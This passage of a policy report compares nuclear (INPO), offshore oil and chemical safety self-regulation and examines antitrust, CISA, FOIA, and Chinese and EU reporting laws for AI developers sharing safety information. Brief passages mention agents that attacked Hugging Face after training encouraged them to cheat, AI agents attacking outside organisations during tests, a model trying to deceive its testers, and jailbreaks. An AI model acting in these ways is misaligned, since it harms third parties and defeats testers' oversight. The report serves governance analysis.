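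This is a different kind of confidentiality from NASA's. The public doesn't see the grades, and a federal appeals court has let the NRC withhold INPO's reports, so a plant's staff can speak frankly to the evaluators. But INPO can't hide the plant's name from the other chief executives, because they can't put pressure on a company they can't identify. (When INPO circulates a general lesson from an evaluation, it does remove the name.)

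The grade also affects insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, covers damage to plants and interruptions to their output. It sees INPO's ratings and charges well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight. None had done so by 2011, and the oil spill commission thought that NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending coverage for any company that tried to leave.

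The NRC backs this system with its power to close a plant. If INPO finds something that the law requires a company to report, it tells the company first, and makes sure the NRC learns of it if the company does not report it. The NRC also uses INPO's operating data and accepts the industry's system for accrediting training.

If a company does not comply, INPO's president can appeal to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The industry uses milder penalties more readily. In 2006 the independent board that accredits training renewed 148 programmes and put 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. Both plants spent heavily on improvements and kept their accreditation.

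### How a lesson reaches the other plants

INPO requires plants to report the most urgent events within six working days, others within 30 days or a little more, and routine ones within 90 days. Its analysts look for anything that could happen elsewhere and issue one of four kinds of report.

| Level | What the report contains | What a plant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after a significant event, a critical problem or a bad trend | Carry them out |
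| 2 | Recommendations on a less severe problem that could affect many plants | Carry them out |
| 3 | An important event and its lessons | Review it and act if appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a trend | Review it and act if appropriate |

When INPO next sends a team to a plant, the team checks what the plant has done about level 1 and 2 reports. Aviation had no such check at Washington's airport, where controllers recommended changes to the helicopter route and the FAA could refuse them.

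By 2007 plants were sending in more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 per plant. INPO gives the example of a plant that found damage inside an emergency diesel generator, which led other plants to inspect theirs before they broke down. At another plant, evaluators checking on an old recommendation found a transformer fault that would probably have caused a catastrophic failure.

Good practice spreads mainly through people. A plant that struggles with one kind of maintenance can ask for help, and INPO will send a team that includes somebody from a plant that does it well. In 2006 INPO made 289 such visits and took along 327 people from the industry. Peers who join an evaluation also take ideas back to their own plants. INPO's members may use what they learn to run their plants better, but not to gain a commercial advantage, and they may not pass INPO's reports to outsiders. INPO can see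 whether a plant has adopted a good practice, which is easier than finding out whether somebody has misused a steerability method.

Sharing with other countries has become harder. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, whose members include two Chinese companies. INPO's policy is to give WANO all its main standards and guidelines. American export controls have recently reduced how much it can share, according to the NRC's report, even though these documents are about running reactors safely.

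### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, shows that INPO's pressure can be strong but slow to work. In December 1984 INPO told the two top executives of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that it had found performance declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5. That evaluation listed 431 shortcomings, a third of them in how staff did their jobs, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by TMI-Alert, a local watchdog group. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, met both executives privately and sent a team to check on progress. INPO raised the grade to 4 after another evaluation in the autumn of 1986.

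Meanwhile, some of the operators were sleeping on duty. The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the crews more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987.

The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting this order. In his own chronology, Pate attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators. His account is more convincing because INPO had good reason to claim the credit. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running after it received one.

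INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It assembled a panel of five people from the industry, at the chief executive's request, to advise on the recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. The panel objected that senior managers were refusing to accept their share of the blame. In September 1987 INPO's evaluators again rated the plant 5.

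In December the company resisted showing INPO its internal investigation, but Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The file was a seven-inch stack of documents about interviews with staff and contractors. It included accounts of an entire control-room crew asleep, and of video games and rubber-band fights.

On 11 January 1988 Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to a committee of the company's board, calling the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complaining that the company had punished operators and plant managers but nobody at headquarters. Pate asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988), and resigned five days later. The chief executive retired in April.

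Three years of private warnings to these two executives had achieved little, but both were gone about three months after INPO took its complaints to a wider audience. INPO had identified what was wrong with the management, and the NRC added financial pressure by ordering the closure. By August 1988 the closure had cost the company more than $90 million, compared with the $1.25 million fine that the NRC proposed that month.

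### Davis-Besse

At Davis-Besse in Ohio, peer review missed a more dangerous problem. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Damage like this takes years to develop, yet neither INPO's regular evaluations nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

INPO calls the discovery a defining moment and blames the problem partly on the plant's safety culture, meaning the priority managers and staff give to safety. INPO's earlier grades for the plant would help in judging the peer review, but they are confidential. Leaks of this kind had occurred at other plants since the early 1980s, so visiting peers may have considered them normal. Any inspection by people from the same industry has this weakness, because they tend to share its blind spots.

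The industry was much better at learning from the damage than at finding it. INPO told every plant to discuss the case with all its managers and supervisors, to assess its own safety culture periodically, and to investigate any abnormal condition it could not readily explain. INPO's teams then checked what each plant had done. In 2003 INPO began specialist visits to look for this kind of corrosion, and by 2007 it reported that plants were finding damage before leaks began.

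### How much of the improvement was due to INPO?

American plants run far better than they did when INPO began.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 63% at a typical plant | Above 91% at the median plant |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 6 at a typical plant | None at most plants |
| Radiation doses and industrial accidents | High | About a seventh of the earlier rates |

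The capacity factor is a plant's output as a percentage of what it would produce running at full power all year. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, going from 63% to 91% adds about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, or 44%. By the end of 2024 the median capacity factor was above 93%. Progress has been less steady on some other measures. INPO wants to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level by 2030, which is proving difficult. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

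It is hard to say how much of the long-term improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined at the start, so nobody can compare members with non-members. Regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and competition in some electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their plants running. The oil spill commission credits INPO with the gains only "in part".

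In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a model to try to isolate INPO's effect. They found that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The finding is useful evidence, but it depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

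INPO also points to bad trends that reversed after it acted. Between 1999 and 2003, for example, emergency shutdowns caused by generator faults rose from about two a year across the industry to about five. INPO began specialist visits in 2004, and by 2007 it thought the trend had levelled off. But INPO tends to step in when a number is unusually high, and such numbers often fall without intervention.

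The record is even less informative about meltdowns, which INPO most wants to prevent. About 100 American reactors have run for some 45 years since Three Mile Island without one, or about 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 4,500 chance of melting down each year, there would have been a 37% chance of no meltdowns over that period. The record therefore doesn't rule out a risk that high, which most people would find alarming.

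INPO probably deserves much of the credit for reliability, because its advice usually also served the owners' financial interests. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At that cost, a plant that went from six such shutdowns a year to none would save $60 million annually, more than half of INPO's budget.

### The oil industry's version

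In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. The commission that investigated it proposed an offshore safety institute modelled on INPO. It argued that oil companies, like nuclear operators, now had a stake in each other's safety, because the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performer. The government also controlled access to the offshore oil, so it could make membership a condition of drilling.

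*Changing Business as Usual* lists several obstacles:

- The industry ranges from global oil companies to small exploration firms, and has less in common than the nuclear utilities did.
- Drilling rigs move around and use varied technology, so it is harder to write one set of standards for them.
- Inspectors from rival companies might see trade secrets.
- Companies that cooperate on safety might face claims that they have broken antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude.

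*The spill report—3* (2011), an editorial in the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal, acknowledged the same obstacles but urged the industry to take the idea seriously.

The commission insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's lobby group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. But the API itself created the new body, the Center for Offshore Safety. Five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) still called for an independent organisation with compulsory membership. About 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors were working in the Gulf of Mexico at the time.

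The center shares lessons among its members and accredits the firms that carry out the safety audits the regulator requires. World Oil (2022) reports that the center represents about 75% of the offshore industry by hours worked. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) puts the members' share of offshore operations at more than 60%. By either measure, a substantial part of the industry does not belong to the center, whereas INPO covers every American nuclear operator.

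The National Academies judge that offshore safety has improved since 2010, but companies differ widely in their commitment to it. The center's indicators worsened for several years before improving in 2021, and the industry's data are not yet good enough to estimate the risk of another disaster. New rules and a new regulator were introduced in the same period, so it would be hard to isolate the center's contribution even with better data.

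The oil industry also lacked a regulator as strong as the NRC. Before the spill, the responsible agency had about one inspector for every 54 facilities in the Gulf, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). The agency's successor still has direct authority only over operators, although contractors do at least 80% of the work.

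### Membership without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985, the year after a deadly gas leak in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow codes on health, safety and the environment. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared American members with other chemical companies and found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership without following the codes.

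The oil spill commission viewed the programme more favourably. It noted that the American trade association could expel members, but attributed the programme's success mainly to executives who pressed their less diligent counterparts at industry meetings. Informal pressure may well have helped in some cases, but King and Lenox's comparison is better evidence about the programme as a whole. INPO's chief executives also rely on peer pressure, but they know whom to press from the inspectors' grades.

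INPO is having trouble recruiting some newcomers to the nuclear industry. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Most of the new developers have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen how INPO could save them money. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. More companies may join, since Oklo, another of the nine, hoped to do so within the year and INPO was in talks with a dozen companies across the wider industry.

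The existing operators have good reason to worry about companies that stay out of INPO, because an accident at a start-up's reactor could damage them all. The NRC is planning fewer inspections, which its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. This reasoning is risky, since companies take INPO seriously partly because a strong regulator backs it. Weaker regulation could therefore make INPO less effective too.

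### INPO's conditions and frontier developers

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons for AI from nuclear power and four from aviation, and uses them to make five recommendations for industry bodies such as the FMF and two for national regulators. Its central argument is that voluntary schemes can apply developers' own expertise and resources to safety without overburdening them. INPO's history supports this, but membership is voluntary only in a narrow sense, because a utility that left could lose its insurance.

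Several conditions helped INPO, and frontier developers meet only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Offshore oil companies | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong since Three Mile Island | Strong after a major spill | Strong for a catastrophe, weaker for lesser failures |
| Few members | 26 utilities in 2011 | About 75 operators and over 1,000 contractors in 2016 | Six in the FMF, with others outside |
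| Little direct competition | Limited to some areas | Substantial | Intense |
| An insurer with influence | NEIL | The commission wanted insurers to see audit scores | None comparable |
| A strong regulator | The NRC can close a plant | Weak before 2010 | No American agency licenses models |

Shared fate gives a good company a reason to help a bad one. Suppose that helping a rival costs a developer $20 million in staff time and lost advantage, and lowers the rival's chance of causing a disaster this year from 2% to 1%. The help pays for itself only if the disaster would cost the helper more than $2 billion. A loss that large is plausible if governments would respond by halting the whole industry. But if the rival's agent only deleted one customer's files, the customer might switch to the helper, which would profit from the failure.

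The six frontier developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet, but too few for peer review to work well. INPO can choose evaluators from dozens of plants, most of which don't compete with the plant being reviewed. Evaluators at a frontier developer would have to come from its five rivals, and they might see unreleased models and research. Members could promise not to exploit what they saw, as INPO's do, but a research idea is easy to reuse and hard to trace. A permanent staff, or outside testers such as METR, would be safer, but peers would no longer take good practices home, which is much of what makes INPO's visits useful.

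Some American utilities now compete with each other and still share safety information through INPO, so competition alone need not end cooperation. However, they all sell the same electricity, and a utility rarely wins customers by having a safer reactor than its neighbour. AI developers do advertise safety, and their safeguards can reduce sales by making a model slower or more likely to refuse requests. INPO's advice, by contrast, has usually made plants more profitable, so its members needed less persuading.

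Developers would also need to agree on what a good grade means. Even though INPO can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses, it did not give chief executives an overall assessment of each plant until 1983. AI developers have no equally accepted measures of how safely they train and run their models.

The insurer and the regulator are the hardest parts of the nuclear system to reproduce. The FMF has published no sanctions for its members, and expulsion would not stop a developer from selling its models. Governments could apply some of this pressure by requiring developers to join an inspection scheme to qualify for certain public contracts, much as the oil spill commission suggested making membership a condition of drilling. At Peach Bottom, private criticism had little effect until the board, the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator all received it. A poor grade for an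 AI developer would likewise have to reach someone who can make its executives act.

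## What the law protects and what it compels

A frontier developer's lawyers may stop it from sharing safety information because of three legal risks. Competitors that exchange information can look like a cartel. Someone harmed by a model may sue the developer and use its disclosures as evidence. Anything the developer tells the government may become public through a records request. American banks and nuclear operators had the same worries, and the law now gives them some protection against each risk. Other laws require companies to tell a government what they know.

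### When competitors compare notes

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. An exchange of technical warnings would normally come under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, because cartels also work by holding back supply.

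Safety is a weak defence in either case. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to weigh public safety against competition.

In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to companies legitimately sharing warnings about cyberattacks. The agencies had found that some companies were holding back on their lawyers' advice, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The agencies reasoned that threat information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. The same is true of information about most jailbreaks, but less true of a new training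 method, which may be part of what AI developers compete over.

A statement by two federal agencies can't stop a state or a private company from suing, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case receives three times the damages. If sharing a warning is worth $500,000 to a developer and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $300 million, the expected loss exceeds the benefit when the chance of losing such a case is greater than 1 in 600. A lawyer might therefore advise against sharing even if they think it is almost certainly legal.

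AI developers appear to be receiving this sort of advice. Chris Meserole, who runs the FMF, testified in 2026 about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of doing this to their models on a large scale, and each developer sees only some of the suspicious accounts. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made the FMF's members cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

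Just Security adds that the agencies made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. The article's two writers have a stake in the argument, since their institute advised on a bill to change the law. Antitrust is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to help its rivals. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks developers already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. Both views could be right, because the example above shows that a small doubt can stop a company from doing something legal.

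### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to deal with the remaining doubt about whether sharing information on cyberattacks could violate antitrust law. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures", which are ways of detecting or stopping one. Companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging this information for a cybersecurity purpose or by helping each other deal with a threat. They still may not fix prices or divide up a market.

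The act also bars lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving this information if the company follows the act's rules. For example, before sharing, it must remove personal details it knows are unrelated to the threat. If the company sends the information to the federal government, the public can't obtain it through a records request, and the company keeps any trade-secret protection it had. Regulators may use the information to write security rules but not to punish the company's lawful activities.

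These protections cover only the sharing, not the failure itself. If thieves steal a bank's customer records and the bank warns other banks how they got in, nobody can sue it for the warning. The customers can still sue over the loss, and a court can order the bank to produce its internal records. The act would therefore not protect an AI developer from the lawsuit it probably fears most, one over harm its model caused.

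### Would the act cover AI safety information?

Just Security considers the act too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover the risks of AI. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, is less pessimistic. He says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI needs, but that Congress should add others, such as one for distillation. Whether the act's definitions are adequate depends on what a developer wants to share.

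| Item | Closest wording in the act | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | "a method of defeating a security control" | One that makes an AI assistant hand over a company's private emails | One that makes a chatbot write abuse or explain how to make a poison |
| Incident report | "the actual or potential harm caused by an incident" | An agent's break-in at another company | A model's attempt to deceive the people testing it |
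| Training method | A "technique" that "detects, prevents, or mitigates" a threat | Training a model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page | Training a model to follow a written set of principles |

Jailbreaks are hard to fit under the act because it defines a security control as something that protects a computer system or its information, while a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a poison protects people. A lawyer could argue that a jailbreak damages the "integrity" of the model, which is itself a computer system. But the act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and many jailbreaks do little more than that.

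The law might cover only part of an incident report. An indicator has to be "necessary to describe or identify" a threat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into another company's computers, so a description of how they did it should qualify. Other developers would also want to know how the agents' training had encouraged them to cheat, but a court might not consider that necessary.

The act protects training methods least, because it covers a method only if the method defends against a cybersecurity threat. That excludes most techniques for making a model honest or keeping it under control. A steerability method such as Constitutional AI can make a model refuse to help hackers, but it can also make the model polite, neutral or loyal to a government. It would be hard to show that a method with so many other uses has the cybersecurity purpose the act requires.

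### A protection with an expiry date

The act protects even information that fits its definitions only while the act is in force. Congress gave it a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Congress revived it that November, let it lapse again briefly at the end of January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. A further extension runs until 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

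Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a ban on government pressure over what people post on social media. The protections for companies that share threat information therefore keep expiring because of a dispute that has little to do with such sharing.

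The effect on sharing seems modest so far. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Established groups can rely on contracts, staff and years of habit, and information they shared before a lapse remains protected. A new group of AI developers would have none of these advantages. It would also need protection that lasts longer than a few months at a time, since a safety method may stay sensitive for years.

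### Keeping reports out of public files

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to ask a federal agency for its records. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A long court case established that this exemption covers INPO's reports, and nuclear operators rely on it to keep them private.

INPO gave the NRC copies of its reports on safety problems at plants, on condition that the NRC did not release them without permission. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group critical of nuclear power, asked for the reports. At the time, courts used a 1974 test that let an agency withhold commercial information only if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of its supplier.

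The federal appeals court in Washington changed the test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). It kept the old standard for information the government had compelled a company to provide. But an agency could now withhold volunteered information if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met this easier standard, so the NRC did not have to hand them over.

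The ruling gave voluntary schemes an advantage over compulsory ones. An agency that ordered companies to report might have had to publish information it could have kept secret if it had only asked for it. Critical Mass objected that agencies and industries could use voluntary arrangements to keep information from the public. The court replied that agencies have no duty to use their powers to maximize disclosure. That may be good law, but the secrecy had a real drawback, because people who lived near a badly run plant had an obvious interest in reading what INPO thought of it.

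In 2019 the Supreme Court replaced the 1974 test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received from the government's food-aid programme. The court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually" keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The owner no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm, even if the government compelled it to provide the information. The court did not decide whether the government's promise is essential. Under a 2016 amendment, agencies must also foresee some harm from release before they can withhold information, and courts have disagreed about what this requires for commercial information.

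An AI developer that tells a federal agency about a failure therefore has a good chance of keeping the details from the public, especially if it first obtains a promise of confidentiality. Sharing the details with other developers doesn't necessarily undermine its claim that they are private. INPO's reports went to every nuclear operator in the country and still counted as private, because the members had agreed not to pass them on. A developer that circulated its findings without such an agreement would find it harder to argue that it had kept them private. The exemption doesn't apply to Congress, which can demand the records from the agency.

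Under a 1972 law, groups that advise federal agencies generally have to meet in public and keep minutes that anyone can read. From 2006 the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let companies and officials discuss threats to power grids, banks and other vital services in private, because the Department of Homeland Security had exempted it from that law. The department closed CIPAC in March 2025. Companies that join its successor, ANCHOR-CI, can't rely on CIPAC's exemption, because the department grants each exemption to a particular council.

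### China's 48-hour rule

All these American laws encourage companies to share by limiting what can happen to them if they do. In September 2021 China introduced a rule that requires companies to share. A company that makes or supplies software, hardware or network equipment in China must report a security flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report must identify the product and version and describe how the flaw works and what damage it could do.

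The rule also limits whom else a finder can tell. Nobody may publish a flaw before a fix is available without first involving the maker and the authorities. It is also illegal to give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A Chinese company in an international sharing group could therefore receive other members' warnings but could not legally send them most of its own.

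In December 2021 the ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component in a huge number of programs. An engineer at the company had found the flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which is normal practice in coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

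*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, provides the best evidence on where the reports go. It draws on Chinese government documents and websites. The ministry shares reports with China's national emergency response centre for computer networks, which passes information to its partners. These include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which runs hacking operations abroad. The partners also include a university and a security company with past links to military hackers.

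This shows that Chinese spies can probably see the reports, but not that they have used a particular one in an attack. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups had begun using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule was a likely reason. Those groups were also becoming more skilled, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the rule was the cause. Even the possibility is a problem for a foreign company, because it couldn't find out whether a report had been used in an attack.

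### Europe's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has an even shorter deadline. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

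The reports go through a single online platform to a national computer emergency team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally forwards them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

| | China's rule | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Any security flaw in its product | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents |
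| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | The industry ministry, which shares it with other bodies | A national emergency team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Limits on spreading the details | Strict for companies and researchers, with few known limits on the state | The national team can delay forwarding a report for security reasons |
| What the company may tell others | Little before a fix, and almost nothing to foreigners | The rule leaves normal vulnerability disclosure in place |

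The European law is much less dangerous to a secret than the Chinese one, although its deadlines make it look stricter. By the time a European report is due, at least one attacker knows about the flaw, so telling the authorities mainly helps the defenders catch up. A Chinese report may concern a flaw that only its finder and the maker know about, which is when it's most valuable to a spy. Both governments want makers to fix their products, but China's ban on telling foreigners makes sense only if the state also wants to control who knows about the flaws.

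The European safeguards are incomplete. In 2023 dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that the law would create a store of unfixed flaws that hackers would try to steal. They also wanted it to forbid governments from using the reports for surveillance or attacks. The option to delay forwarding a report partly addresses the first worry, because fewer agencies then hold the details. How much the second worries a company depends on how far it trusts 27 governments. The law does promise that reporting alone will not increase a company's liability.

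### A circle is only as closed as its members' laws

Telling a member about a flaw can legally oblige that member to report it. Suppose six AI developers agree to keep a newly discovered flaw secret for 90 days, and one of them sells an affected product in China. Once that developer knows about the flaw, it has two days to inform the ministry. The Chinese government would then know about the flaw long before the 90 days were up, even if the other five developers kept their promise.

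In the EU, the same warning would create no duty to report until the company learned that someone was exploiting the flaw. A sharing group could plan for this duty by agreeing in advance what a member will tell the authorities and that the member will warn the others at the same time.

A confidentiality agreement can't excuse a company from obeying the law. The group could instead leave the company out or tell it later, as Microsoft now does with partners in countries that have mandatory disclosure laws. A developer with an office in such a country could also join on condition that the office never sees the group's material. That would be hard to check from outside, and the company would still have to report if somebody told the office by mistake.

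Safety methods fall outside both rules, because a way of training a model is not a flaw in a product, but governments may still be able to demand them under other laws. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and its wording is broad enough to cover a research paper. Western governments can also make companies hand over information, including through court orders, and a government might one day want a steerability method for its own purposes. A group that excluded only Chinese companies would be assuming that every member's government will remain trustworthy for as long as the method matters.

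### Antitrust protection for AI developers

Several groups have asked American regulators for a version of the 2014 statement that covers AI. The Department of Justice and the FTC invited comments on new collaboration guidelines in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns for less regulation, urged the agencies to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Lawfare suggests a more modest step: the agencies would announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

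The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would go further by letting companies exchange information about six kinds of risk without violating antitrust law. The risks include AI that evades human control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model to reduce such a risk, if they notified the Department of Justice first. The public would have no right to see those notices.

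The bill has safeguards. A company that relied on it in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, and that at most an insubstantial part of its action served any other purpose. It would also need internal controls on other uses of what it received. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a collaboration that was likely to increase the risks overall.

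These conditions suit failure reports better than safety methods. A developer that receives a list of accounts used for distillation can block them without using the list for anything else. If it receives a better training method, it will probably use it in its next product, and the method may make that product more pleasant to use as well as easier to control. The company would have to convince a court that this commercial benefit was insubstantial, so a cautious lawyer might give the same advice as before the bill.

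The part about delays has attracted most of the opposition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an antitrust exemption so that developers could slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

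Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One, quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. But the question was about agreements to slow down or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not about sharing a warning or a research result, which leaves each company free to release what it likes. If Congress protected only that kind of sharing and not joint delays, the objections would be much weaker. Some concern would remain, because a closed group of large developers could still gain an advantage by keeping useful safety research from smaller ones.

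### Protection from lawsuits

Proposals to limit liability differ in what they would protect. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarises a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, which proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. In a voluntary version, developers could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. The scheme could then withhold the deposit from a dishonest member, whereas the FMF has nothing it can take away.

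An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed to protect developers from lawsuits over the harm itself. It covered disasters including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Anthropic lobbied against the bill and asked for stronger accountability, according to ChatAI's *AI Giants Battle Over Illinois Bill That Shields Companies From Liability* (2026).

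The usual objection to safe harbours, that they shield companies from accountability, applies much more strongly to the Illinois bill than to Kolt's proposal. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that was merely careless could cause a disaster and owe the victims nothing if it had published the right documents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, because the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to take their other duties seriously. That threat matters more where regulators are weak, and no American agency can currently refuse a frontier model a licence.

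A smaller risk of Kolt's approach is that a company might report a failure to make the evidence unusable. Congress could prevent this by borrowing from aviation, where the regulator can't use a pilot's report but can still act on what it learns elsewhere. Victims of an AI failure could not quote the developer's report in court, but they could sue over the harm and demand the company's original logs. Reporting a failure would then neither help nor hurt the developer in court.

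## What AI developers share today

Six frontier developers have privately exchanged some safety and security information since March 2025, without waiting for Congress to settle these legal questions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked several outside organisations during tests, and other companies responded by drafting a second scheme for sharing information. Governments have also begun asking for reports.

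### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When the FMF started in July 2023, its mandate included building secure channels for information about AI risks. All six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the FMF had spent about a year working with their experts and lawyers on its scope and legal protections, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meanwhile, the FMF tried a simpler method. It helped notify researchers working on the same problems at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats.

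The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or training data that someone has tampered with
- threats from people trying to break into a model or manipulate it, including who they are and what traces they leave
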